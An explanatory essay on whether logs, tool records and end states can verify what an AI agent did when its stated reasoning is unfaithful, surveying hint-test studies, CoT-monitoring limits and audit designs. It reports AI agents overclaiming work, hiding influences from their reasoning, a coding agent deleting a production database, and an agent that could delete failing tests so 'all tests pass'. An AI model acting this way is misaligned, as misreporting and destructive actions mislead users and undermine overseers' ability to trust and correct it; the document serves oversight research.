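# Can behavioural records establish what an AI agent did when its stated reasoning is unfaithful?

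## What is the difference between what an agent did and why it says it did it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools. People use agents to fix bugs, book travel, search databases and investigate outages, often with nobody watching each step. When the agent finishes, it writes a message about its work, which is all that many users read. That message tends to mix statements about what the agent did ("I ran the tests") with statements about why ("I chose this fix because it is safer").

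What an agent did and why it did it require different evidence. Ordinary software can store evidence of what the agent did, such as its commands and their outputs, the files it changed, and its network traffic. Any stored evidence of this kind is a behavioural record. The only evidence of why the agent acted is usually its own explanation, and experiments have repeatedly found that such explanations can misstate what drove the model. Whether behavioural records can establish the truth about an agent's conduct without relying on its explanations depends on which statement one wants to check.

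### The parts of a run

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to review 40 files in a software project for bugs, run the test suite (the project's automatic checks) and report back. Six of the files are in a folder named `client`.

An agent's language model only turns text into text. It receives the user's request, a list of available tools and everything that has happened in the run so far, then performs a very large amount of arithmetic to produce new text piece by piece. Whatever leads the agent to open one file rather than another happens in that arithmetic, and ordinary logs do not record the intermediate numbers.

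The model often writes reasoning text first, also known as a chain of thought. Here it might write that it will start with the login code and that `client` looks machine-generated. Users seldom see the original text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, developers receive a summary written by a different model, and many Claude models return no summary unless the developer asks for one. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company withholds the raw text and provides a summary on request. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent saves to disk and finding a long encrypted signature in place of the reasoning. So a person who wants to know why the agent skipped a folder may be reading a summary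 of text that may itself misdescribe the computation.

The model then makes a tool call. It cannot open a file itself, so it writes a structured request, such as one for a tool named `read_file` with the path `src/login.py`, and stops. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model for another round. OpenAI's *Function calling* specifies that each output should carry a reference to the call that produced it, so an investigator can later match every request with its result. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists other things the harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call and when the run may stop. The same model can therefore behave differently in a different harness.

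Some tool calls change the world, while others, such as opening a file, do not. An agent that fixes a bug alters the source code, and one with wide permissions could email a customer or delete a database. The end state is the condition of files, databases and outside systems after the agent has finished.

If the harness keeps a log, it writes an entry for the call and its output. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists an auditable record among the components of a harness, but adds that not every harness has all the optional ones. The transcript is the step-by-step log of one run, with messages, tool calls, outputs and sometimes reasoning text. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and sends the user's software a list of what ran and what came back, so the user's log of those steps is a copy of Anthropic's account.

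The run ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and this message is the final report. The model writes it the same way it writes everything else. The harness does not compile it from the log, so the model can write "I read all 40 files" even if the transcript records fewer.

### Claims about events, outcomes and reasons

The sentences in this table could come from the final reports of different runs of the same review.

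| Sentence | Kind of claim | What would make it true | Where the evidence would lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I read all 40 files" | Event | The contents of all 40 files reached the model during the run | Tool calls and their outputs |
| "All tests pass" | Outcome | The test suite finds no failures in the files as the agent left them | The end state |
| "I skipped the folder because it was generated code" | Reason | The agent treated the folder as generated code, and this made the difference to its choice | Reruns with something changed, or the model's internal computation |

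Event claims are mostly easy to check, but someone has to define the verb first. A command that lists a folder's contents can show the model 40 file names and none of the code. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) say that an agent has read content when a tool call brings it into the agent's context, the text the model has to work from. They count a file as "touched" once the agent has read at least one line that appears in no other file. By this generous standard, a keyword search that returns one such line from each file would touch all 40, though few people would call that a review. "I read all 40 files" can therefore be true on one definition and false on a stricter one, even when everyone agrees on what is in the log.

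Claims about how an agent worked are also event claims. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open each of fifty files individually. The assistant agrees, then issues a single batched call covering all fifty. Even if it summarised the files well, its claim "I opened each file individually" would be false.

An outcome claim is about the state of the world after the run, however the agent got there. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message is "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered records, similarly collects the final file paths and contents from outside the agent and scores them.

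Checking the coding agent's claim that "all tests pass" means running the test suite again on the files it left behind. A passing run in the transcript may not be enough, because the agent may have edited a file afterwards and made the claim false by the time the user reads it. Conversely, the claim may be true even if the agent never ran the tests.

Claims about reasons raise a different problem. If the transcript contains the sentence "I skipped the folder because it was generated code", this proves only that the agent wrote the sentence. Finding generated code in the folder does not establish the agent's reason either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which are the ones the person acts on. Its example is a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child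 obesity, which is a good reason for it, but ministers impose it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Similarly, the fact that the folder contained generated code could be an excellent reason to skip it without being the agent's reason for doing so.

It is debatable whether a language model has motivating reasons in the full philosophical sense, but checking an agent's explanation requires only a weaker sense. If an agent says it skipped a folder because the code in it was generated, the explanation is true in this weaker sense if the agent would have opened the folder had it not believed the code was generated.

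Identical actions can have different causes. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes two hypothetical runs of an agent that diagnoses a database failure. Both times the agent checks the listener, the process that accepts connections to the database. In one run it does so because it plans to check the infrastructure layer by layer, and in the other because it has noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message. The tool calls are the same, so nobody could distinguish the runs from a record of tool calls alone.

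### Unfaithful reasoning, false reports and false beliefs

People often call three different faults "lying" or "hallucinating". An agent's reasoning text can misstate what caused a choice, which makes the reasoning unfaithful. Its final report can misstate what it did. The agent can also have a false belief about the world, meaning only that its actions and text treat something false as true. The review of the 40 files can have any one of these faults without the other two.

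Suppose an agent's reasoning is unfaithful. It opens 34 of 40 files and skips the six in `client`. The agent's stated reason is that the folder holds generated code, which is true. But it actually skipped the files because they are enormous, and would have done so even if a person had written them. Its final report reads "I read 34 of the 40 files and did not open `client`." That report is accurate, so comparing it with the log would not reveal that the explanation is wrong.

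Suppose instead that the agent skips the folder because the code is generated. Its reasoning text correctly gives that as the reason and notes that six files remain unopened, but the agent then claims in its final report that it read all 40. This is an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. Smyth and colleagues stress that this definition requires no inference about intent, and they distinguish overclaims from related faults by what the statement is checked against. An overclaim is checked against the agent's own tool records and a hallucination against the input or general knowledge, while unfaithful reasoning is a failure to mention what drove the answer. Vispute and Kadam describe a mismatch that is just as easy to check without knowing the agent's motives, in which an agent reports a search in the Montreal region when the request it sent named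 Ashburn.

An agent's reasoning text and report can both be honest even when the agent acts on a false belief. Suppose the project's documentation describes `client` as generated code, but a developer has since rewritten it by hand. The agent relies on the documentation, gives that as its reason, and reports that it read 34 files and skipped six that it took to be generated. It has described its acts and reasons truthfully, but nobody has reviewed the six handwritten files. The *Reasons for Action* entry gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief is false, but it still explains why he kills her.

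Such mistakes can do damage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, describes a case in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI allegedly carried on as if a directory existed when it did not. The file moves that followed overwrote all but one of the user's files.

An agent can therefore be right about its acts and wrong about its reasons, as it would be if the first of these reports had added "because it was generated code". The reverse also happens. An example would be an agent that reports "I skipped `client` because it was generated code, and I read the other 34 files" when it did skip the folder for that reason but opened only 30 of the other files.

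A claim about why an agent acted can include a claim about what it did. For example, "I skipped the folder because it was generated code" is true only if the agent skipped the folder. If the transcript shows that the folder's contents entered the model's context, the explanation is false whatever the agent's reasons were. A record can therefore sometimes refute an explanation, but confirming one takes more evidence.

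### Ground truth

The ground truth for a statement is the fact someone checks it against. If an agent says "I read all 40 files", the ground truth is what the harness delivered to the model. For "all tests pass", it is how the finished code behaves. For a claim about why the agent made a choice, it is whatever in the model's computation produced that choice.

Engineers often call the log the ground truth. Vispute and Kadam use the phrase for tool calls that separate software captures outside the agent's control. Shin compares the log to a mirror and the agent's words to a portrait. Both usages are reasonable as long as the log is complete and genuine, which somebody has to ensure. But if an agent opens a file and the log entry is missing, the agent still opened the file. The log is therefore evidence of what the agent did, and usually much better evidence than the agent's final report.

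Users need to know what an agent did because they act on its reports. A user who reads "I read all 40 files and found no bugs" may release the software that afternoon. A review that finds no bugs leaves the project unchanged, just as if no review had taken place, so only a record of the agent reading the files can show whether it did.

Investigators need this distinction after something has gone wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Jer Crane, founder of the small software company PocketOS, said a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and backups on April 24, 2026. By Crane's account, the agent did it with a single call to the company's cloud provider. Afterwards the agent wrote the confession quoted in the headline. The provider's records could confirm or refute that the call happened, but the agent's later account of its own conduct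 does not establish why it made the call. The company would need to know why to prevent a repeat, because an agent that mistook one database for another calls for a different remedy from one that knew which database it was deleting.

To measure how often agents misreport their work, researchers need to know what the agent did in each run. Smyth and colleagues therefore plant defects in the files under review and record beforehand which lines an agent must see to find each one. There is no such list for an agent's reasons. Researchers have to introduce a known cause of the model's choice, for instance by putting a hint at the answer in the question, and then check whether the reasoning text mentions it.

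## How far can an agent's stated reasoning be trusted?

Reasoning text is faithful when it correctly represents what caused the model's answer or action. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) require that the steps be sound, that the conclusion causally depend on them, and that they disclose all the relevant causes. Soundness matters least for checking an agent's explanation, since a model could reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. To test causal dependence, Barez and colleagues propose replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant to it.

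### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" in a stronger and a weaker sense. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines the stronger one, mechanistic faithfulness. A reasoning step is mechanistically faithful if the model's activations, the intermediate numbers in its computation, encode the step's content and this encoding helps to cause the output. Researchers can show that the encoding helps to cause the output only by interfering with the computation.

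Li and colleagues studied a model that reviews code for security flaws. They found a pattern in its activations that accompanies statements identifying a vulnerability, then held that pattern at its average value while the model worked, so it could no longer vary from case to case. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same to random patterns. The statement identifying a vulnerability disappeared from 13 of the 27 texts that had contained one. The difference in verdicts is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051), and they treat the result as evidence relevant to faithfulness, well short of a full validation.

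Behavioural faithfulness is the weaker sense, and an observer can judge it from what the model writes and does. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use self-driving cars to explain how it differs from mechanistic faithfulness. A driving model that writes "turn right" and then turns right is consistent. To be mechanistically faithful, it must also plan a path that bends right when someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right". Consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model could compute its path directly from the camera image and write text that happens to match.

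Researchers draw the boundary between the two senses differently. Foutter and colleagues count overwriting the text as a mechanistic test, while *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) classes it as behavioural and keeps "mechanistic" for changes to the model's hidden states. Under either definition, nobody can observe faithfulness directly, and *SIFT* (2026) notes that researchers have to approximate it.

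### The hint test

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that plant hints in questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) sets out the procedure formally.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say D, and ask again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D."
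3. Keep the case only if the model now answers D.
4. Check whether the reasoning text admits that the hint played a part.

The faithfulness rate is the number of admissions divided by the number of switches. If 50 answers out of 200 switch to the hinted option and the model admits using the hint in 10 of those 50 cases, the rate is 20%. The other 150 questions are excluded because nothing shows that the hint affected their answers. Another language model usually reads the texts in step 4. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used for this agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, so small differences between published rates mean little.

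There is a complication, which is that models choose their words partly at random. Some answers would have landed on D without any hint. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, correct for this with a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases of a disease an exposure accounts for. Let *p*₁ be the share of runs that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and *p*₀ the share when it is absent. Then at least

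(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the hinted answers depended on the hint. Suppose the model answers D in 60% of runs with the hint and 15% without it. At least 45/60, or 75%, of the D answers given with the hint depended on it. If only 30% of those answers come with an admission, the reasoning text hid the hint's influence in at least 45% of them.

Turpin and colleagues published an early and much-cited version of the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the ordering.

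Those models wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed its use of the hint 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful texts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the scenarios their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

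A user who reads only the final answer learns even less about what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither the reasoning text nor the answer acknowledged it.

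Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested subtler hints in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They gave seven reasoning models everyday tasks, such as choosing a flight, and added a detail irrelevant to the stated criteria. In one version of the flight task, the user mentions in passing that one airline has faced criticism over its labour practices. In the matching version, the user tells the model to act on that fact and hide having done so. A second model, told which detail to look for, then read the reasoning text. When the user had asked for concealment, it detected 60–94% of the choices that the detail had changed, because the reasoning tended to mention the instruction. With the passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task. Instructions that a developer might add to reduce this sort of bias lowered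 detection further. In the task with everyday choices, it fell from 16% to 5%, while the remark continued to influence the choices.

### Ordinary questions and agents' decisions

Real users seldom plant hints, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of plain questions that differ only in the order of two names. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. Here it argued that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but the two don't follow from any single rule about geography.

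Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models and one pretrained baseline on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no. By this strict standard, the rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These rates are not comparable with the much higher ones from hint tests, which count only cases where the hint has already changed the model's answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that the differences might arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls.

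Even an attentive reader may fail to get the relevant information from reasoning text. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a 2026 ICML paper by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, presents nine tasks on which AI monitors and human reviewers frequently did no better than chance. In one task, the reader sees part of a model's reasoning about a maths problem and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (words or fragments of words). To find the right answer, the researchers ran the model 50 times from the same point and kept only cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. One version of their GPT-5.2 monitor predicted "yes" every time. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations did far better, so the activations contained information that the monitor could not get from the text. However, the researchers favoured tasks on which monitors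 do badly, so these results do not show how often readers fail in general.

Other researchers edit the reasoning text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the text short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), Khanzadeh tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o by replacing its first reasoning step with a contradictory one, letting it continue from there and comparing the final answers. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of science cases and 20% of mathematics cases. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning is "Reasoning Theater".

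That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The results come from only 30 reasoning texts, and the agent wrote the later steps afresh, so it could notice the planted error and correct it. In one case the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent still reached its original answer. If the later steps openly rejected the false premise, the reasoning text would accurately describe how the agent reached that answer. The low figure for mathematics is easier to interpret, since it suggests that answers to calculations do depend on the written steps.

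An agent's actions can also be compared with its stated decisions. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and checked separately whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning and whether the action matched the stated decision. When the agents had to put their decision on a labelled line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a cruder program guessed Haiku's decision from phrases such as "should raise", the measured rate was 26.4%, because the program often picked up moves that the model had mentioned but then rejected. Poor measurement can evidently make agents seem much less faithful than they are.

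The agent's stated decision was an excellent guide to what it would do next, but its stated rule sometimes did not determine that decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the price of staying in at 0.167 of the pot, and wrote down a rule to raise whenever the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Wang found 218 decisions of this sort, and 99.5% of them erred towards caution. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

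### Behaviour as the yardstick

All these experiments detect false explanations by looking at what the model does. In the hint test, the experimenter changes the prompt and checks whether the answer changes. Arcuschin and colleagues swap two names, Khanzadeh rewrites a step, and Wang compares the agent's rule with the move it chose. Li and colleagues intervene in the model's internal computation, but they too measure the effect by whether the verdict changes. Reading the reasoning alone would have revealed few of these faults, because most of the unfaithful explanations were plausible.

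Psychologists had already used the same method on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. The experimenters detected the effect by comparing the choices of many shoppers. Turpin and colleagues used a similar comparison to detect a position effect that their models' explanations left out.

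The stocking experiment also shows a limit of the method. About a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair if position had made no difference, so the experiment could not establish that position had decided any particular shopper's choice. Bürger and colleagues likewise note that experiments that vary a model's input can show that a certain share of its explanations hide an influence, but cannot identify which ones. This is a problem for anyone investigating a single incident, because the record holds one run under one set of inputs. A good score does not prove that the explanations are true, either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model could pass every behavioural test in the study while its explanation never drew on the real cause of the answer.

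### When unfaithful reasoning is still informative

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test is too harsh, because no short explanation can list everything that influenced an answer, and that an explanation that omits a hint may only be incomplete. They took explanations that the hint test had labelled unfaithful and replaced each with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, so those explanations had contributed to the answer despite omitting the hint. They also sampled many explanations for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one small Google model but below 50% for two other models. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual markers, extra samples hardly helped.

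This is a good reason not to equate omission with fabrication. But it is less useful to someone overseeing an agent, who has one explanation from one run and needs to know what it left out.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025) offers a more practical defence of stated reasoning. A model produces each piece of text in a single pass of computation, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, treats reasoning text as a scratchpad for work that takes more than one pass. A model can use a simple hint such as "the answer is A" in one pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. If a hint takes many passes to work out, some of that work should appear in the text.

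To test this, METR gave models maths problems that they always got wrong, together with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a fake email exchange containing a brainteaser whose solution, plus four, was the answer to the problem. The models had to give a number rather than choose from a list, so lucky guesses were unlikely. Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not decipher the clue without reasoning text, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned using a clue.

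METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue. Suppose the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is. That account of where the sum came from is false, but a reader can still see that the model did not solve the original problem. METR built an automatic detector to look for such signs. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it did not. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, which the models often used without acknowledging them. These figures come from favourable conditions, because METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the detector only had to distinguish a real solution from an answer the model could not have reached on its own.

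More recent models show a similar pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models. All of them silently followed simple hints to a wrong answer more often than they chose that answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that took the hint generally wrote out the calculation. In another experiment with more kinds of hint, models often reasoned openly even when they could have decoded the hint silently. Dhoot and Hao warn that this openness could disappear if training rewarded models for evading a monitor.

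Duzan and Stickland found a smaller benefit from making the task harder. They broke the fact about the airline into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, so the model had to reason in writing to connect the airline with the misconduct. Detection rose from 12% to 51%, which still leaves about half of the changed choices unexplained.

In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues identified a reason for such failures. A model may need written reasoning to complete a task, but not for every factor that influences its answer. In a medical diagnosis, for example, it might need many written steps to interpret laboratory values but take account of the patient's sex in a single pass. The researchers tested models on a difficult diagnosis task. In cases where the chance of a correct answer without written reasoning was below 1%, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and one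 clinical attribute at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the reasoning text.

This is compatible with METR's result, because the model in METR's experiment had to work out the clue. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning text to reveal an influence when the model has to spend many consecutive passes on it. By that logic, an agent planning sabotage across several files would probably leave signs of the plan in its text, but an agent that skips a folder because the files are enormous might leave no sign of that reason, since noticing a file's size takes few passes.

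## Why might a record of actions escape the problem of unfaithful reasoning?

The harness carries out an agent's tool calls, so it can log them without relying on what the agent writes about them. The case for behavioural records rests on this independence, which helps with only some claims.

### The argument and its premises

Let H be the hidden computation inside the model, R the reasoning text, A the action that the harness carries out, E the effect of that action on files and other systems, and L the log. The hidden computation produces both the text and the action, but the log comes from the action and its effect:

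- H → R
- H → A → E
- A, E → L

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Unfaithful reasoning is a mismatch between H and R.
2. An event claim, such as "I ran the tests", is about A and E.
3. Ordinary software writes L from A and E, without using R.
4. L is good enough to show whether the event happened.
5. Therefore, someone can check an event claim against L even if R is entirely false.

The conclusion does not extend to claims about why an agent acted, because those are claims about the agent's computation (H), and different computations can leave the same log. Vispute and Kadam describe two database investigations where this happens.

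Unfaithfulness is, by definition, a mismatch between H and R. The argument holds however often the reasoning text is wrong.

Claims about events may involve more than actions and effects. "I deleted the test folder" describes only an action and its effect, but "I accidentally deleted the test folder" also describes what the agent thought it was doing. A log can show that the agent deleted the folder without showing whether it did so by accident.

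The log does depend on the model's words, because a tool call is text produced by the same hidden computation as the stated reasoning. But the call can't misdescribe an action, because it is a request that the harness carries out as written, not a description. If the call contains the path `src/login.py`, the harness opens that file, even if the reasoning names another one.

Tool calls can contain the agent's own descriptions of what it did, though. An agent that saves its changes to a project usually attaches a short message, such as "reviewed all files, tests pass". The log proves that the agent attached this message, but not that the message is true. An investigator who treats it as evidence of a review is again relying on the agent's word.

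The remaining premise, that the log is good enough, is a factual claim about a particular log, and the argument depends mostly on it.

### Four conditions on the record

An event has to pass through several stages before anyone can reach a verdict about it. Software must notice it, describe it accurately and store the description safely, and then somebody must interpret what is there. This gives four conditions:

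1. The log captures everything relevant to the claim.
2. It shows what the software really executed.
3. Something outside the agent's influence writes it.
4. Whoever checks it reads it correctly.

How complete a log needs to be depends on the claim being checked. A single genuine entry is enough to confirm "I opened `src/login.py`" or to refute "I never opened `client`". Refuting "I read all 40 files" relies on a missing entry, which is evidence only if the log would have recorded the event had it happened. Smyth and colleagues faced this problem when they counted the files agents had read. Some agents start other agents, called subagents, to do part of their work, and the software stored the subagents' activity separately. Smyth and colleagues collected those records before counting, because otherwise a file that only a subagent had opened would have looked unread.

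*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a checking tool that separately reports whether a log is internally consistent, whether it matches a digest (a short fingerprint of its contents) kept elsewhere, and whether it accounts for every attempt. A log can remain consistent after someone cuts off its end, so only an independent record of its expected length reveals the cut.

The second condition matters because an agent can request something that never takes effect. A command to save a report may fail without an error, leaving the command in the transcript but no new report on the disk.

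For the third condition, Vispute and Kadam propose three pieces of software that monitor the agent from outside. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. Another logs each shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) before it runs, and the last records files being created, changed or deleted. All three write to a directory that the agent can read but not alter. After the run, a script compares these logs with the agent's own account of its steps. A step that appears only in the agent's account may be fabricated, and one that appears only in the logs was left out of the account. Vispute and Kadam accept that none of this makes the agent's stated intentions trustworthy. They have planned a full evaluation but not carried it out, so it is not known how well the comparison works in practice.

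An authentic record can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. For example, a genuine folder listing does not prove that an agent read the files in it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore checks separately whether anyone has altered the record and whether it supports the claim.

### How far each source depends on the agent

Financial auditors have a similar problem, since much of the evidence about a company comes from the company. The US standard on audit evidence, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. The same principle gives a rough ranking of the sources of evidence about an agent, from the most dependent on the agent to the least.

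1. The final report. The agent writes all of it.
2. Notes the agent keeps, such as a to-do list with items ticked off. These look like records, but a tick is just another claim. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) recommends trusting a note that a safety step took place only if an independent log confirms it.
3. The harness transcript. The harness writes down the calls and outputs, but the agent chooses the commands, and one command can start other programs whose activity never reaches the transcript.
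4. Operating-system and network logs. These cover whatever those other programs do as well.
5. The end state. Anyone can inspect it afterwards without needing a log at all.
6. Records held by outside parties, such as a bank or an email provider. The agent can usually add to them only by making a real request, and it usually can't edit them.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, give a technical reason for trusting system logs more than the transcript. An agent's software changes often, and a single shell command can escape the software's built-in logging. But to affect anything outside its own process, the agent has to go through the operating system's kernel or the network. Their tool monitors both, and it slowed three ordinary coding tasks by 2.9% on average. However, a system log has little context. It can show that a program wrote to a file, but it can't by itself distinguish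 a useful script from a malicious one.

The end state's place in the list is debatable. Although it is independent of what the agent reports, the agent's actions produced it. An agent that can edit the tests could make "all tests pass" true by deleting the ones that fail.

Relevance also matters. The audit standard treats it as a separate question from independence, and for agents the more independent source is sometimes less relevant. Suppose the coding agent runs a script that opens all 40 files and prints the number of lines in each. The operating system logs 40 opened files, but the model receives only 40 numbers. Whether the agent read the files depends on what the model received, and the harness transcript is better evidence of that than the operating system log.

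| Claim | Record that settles it | Record that could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I read all 40 files" | Tool outputs in the transcript, including those of subagents | Operating-system log of opened files |
| "I ran the test suite" | The command and its output, or a system log of the programs that ran | The end state, which may look the same either way |
| "All tests pass" | A fresh run of the original tests on the end state | A passing run from before the last edit |
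| "`client` is unchanged" | A comparison of the folder before and after the run | The transcript, if a script changed files without reporting it |
| "I emailed the results to your team" | The email provider's records | The agent's request to send the email |
| "I skipped `client` because it was generated code" | The transcript, for the skipping only | The agent's reasoning text |

Anyone who tells a user that an agent's work is "verified" should therefore say which record supports that claim. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends stating who or what checked the work, which evidence the checker used and how separate the checker was from the agent.

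### Matching a claim to its evidence

Even the right record can be hard to audit, because the transcript of a long run can contain thousands of entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) distinguishes visibility from auditability and presents a system that turns the transcript into a graph whose links have types. An action "uses" or "produces" a file, a test "checks" a change, and a result "supports" a claim. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original log entries.

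In one case study, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard and a new test, and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned only one passing run, but the transcript showed that the first run covered the main behaviour and a second covered the safeguard. Someone reading only the report would know that tests had passed, but not what those tests covered.

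Kim and colleagues note that ordinary code extracts the log entries, so the same transcript always yields the same entries, but a language model draws the links and can make mistakes. They present two case studies and no error rate, so the graph is best used as an index to the log.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, measured how well a similar approach works. In their worked example, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report, and the agent replies only that the report is updated. Checking three statements about this run takes three different kinds of evidence:

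- Whether the stored savings goal is $20,000 depends on the end state alone.
- Whether the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data requires both records. The report contains $1,147, while the data that the agent retrieved gives $1,832.48.
- Whether the agent looked up the bank account before it reported the total depends on the order of events in the transcript.

Their program, Sauron, uses one language model to search the records and propose findings, each of which must point to its source. Code compares exact values. If a finding needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the finding and the cited passage, so the reasoning from the search can't influence the judgment. The program rejects any finding whose source it cannot retrieve, such as the example's proposed finding that the agent emailed the report.

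Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's verdicts with human judgments on 2,586 criteria from 100 runs. Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96, and a judge that read only the agent's final response had 0.65. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed failures and false alarms. In a separate test with planted faults, Sauron detected 97% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs. Two rival judges detected only 74% and 84%, even with the whole transcript. Both were especially poor at noticing when a write had silently failed, and flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. They had the evidence but did not compare the action with the end state. All these runs came from one agent model doing personal-assistant tasks, so the figures may not apply to other work.

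Sauron marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before finding enough evidence. This default is reasonable for grading but risky in an investigation, where "the agent did not do this" and "the record does not show whether it did" can have very different consequences. *Bounded Loops* argues for reporting missing evidence as a separate result.

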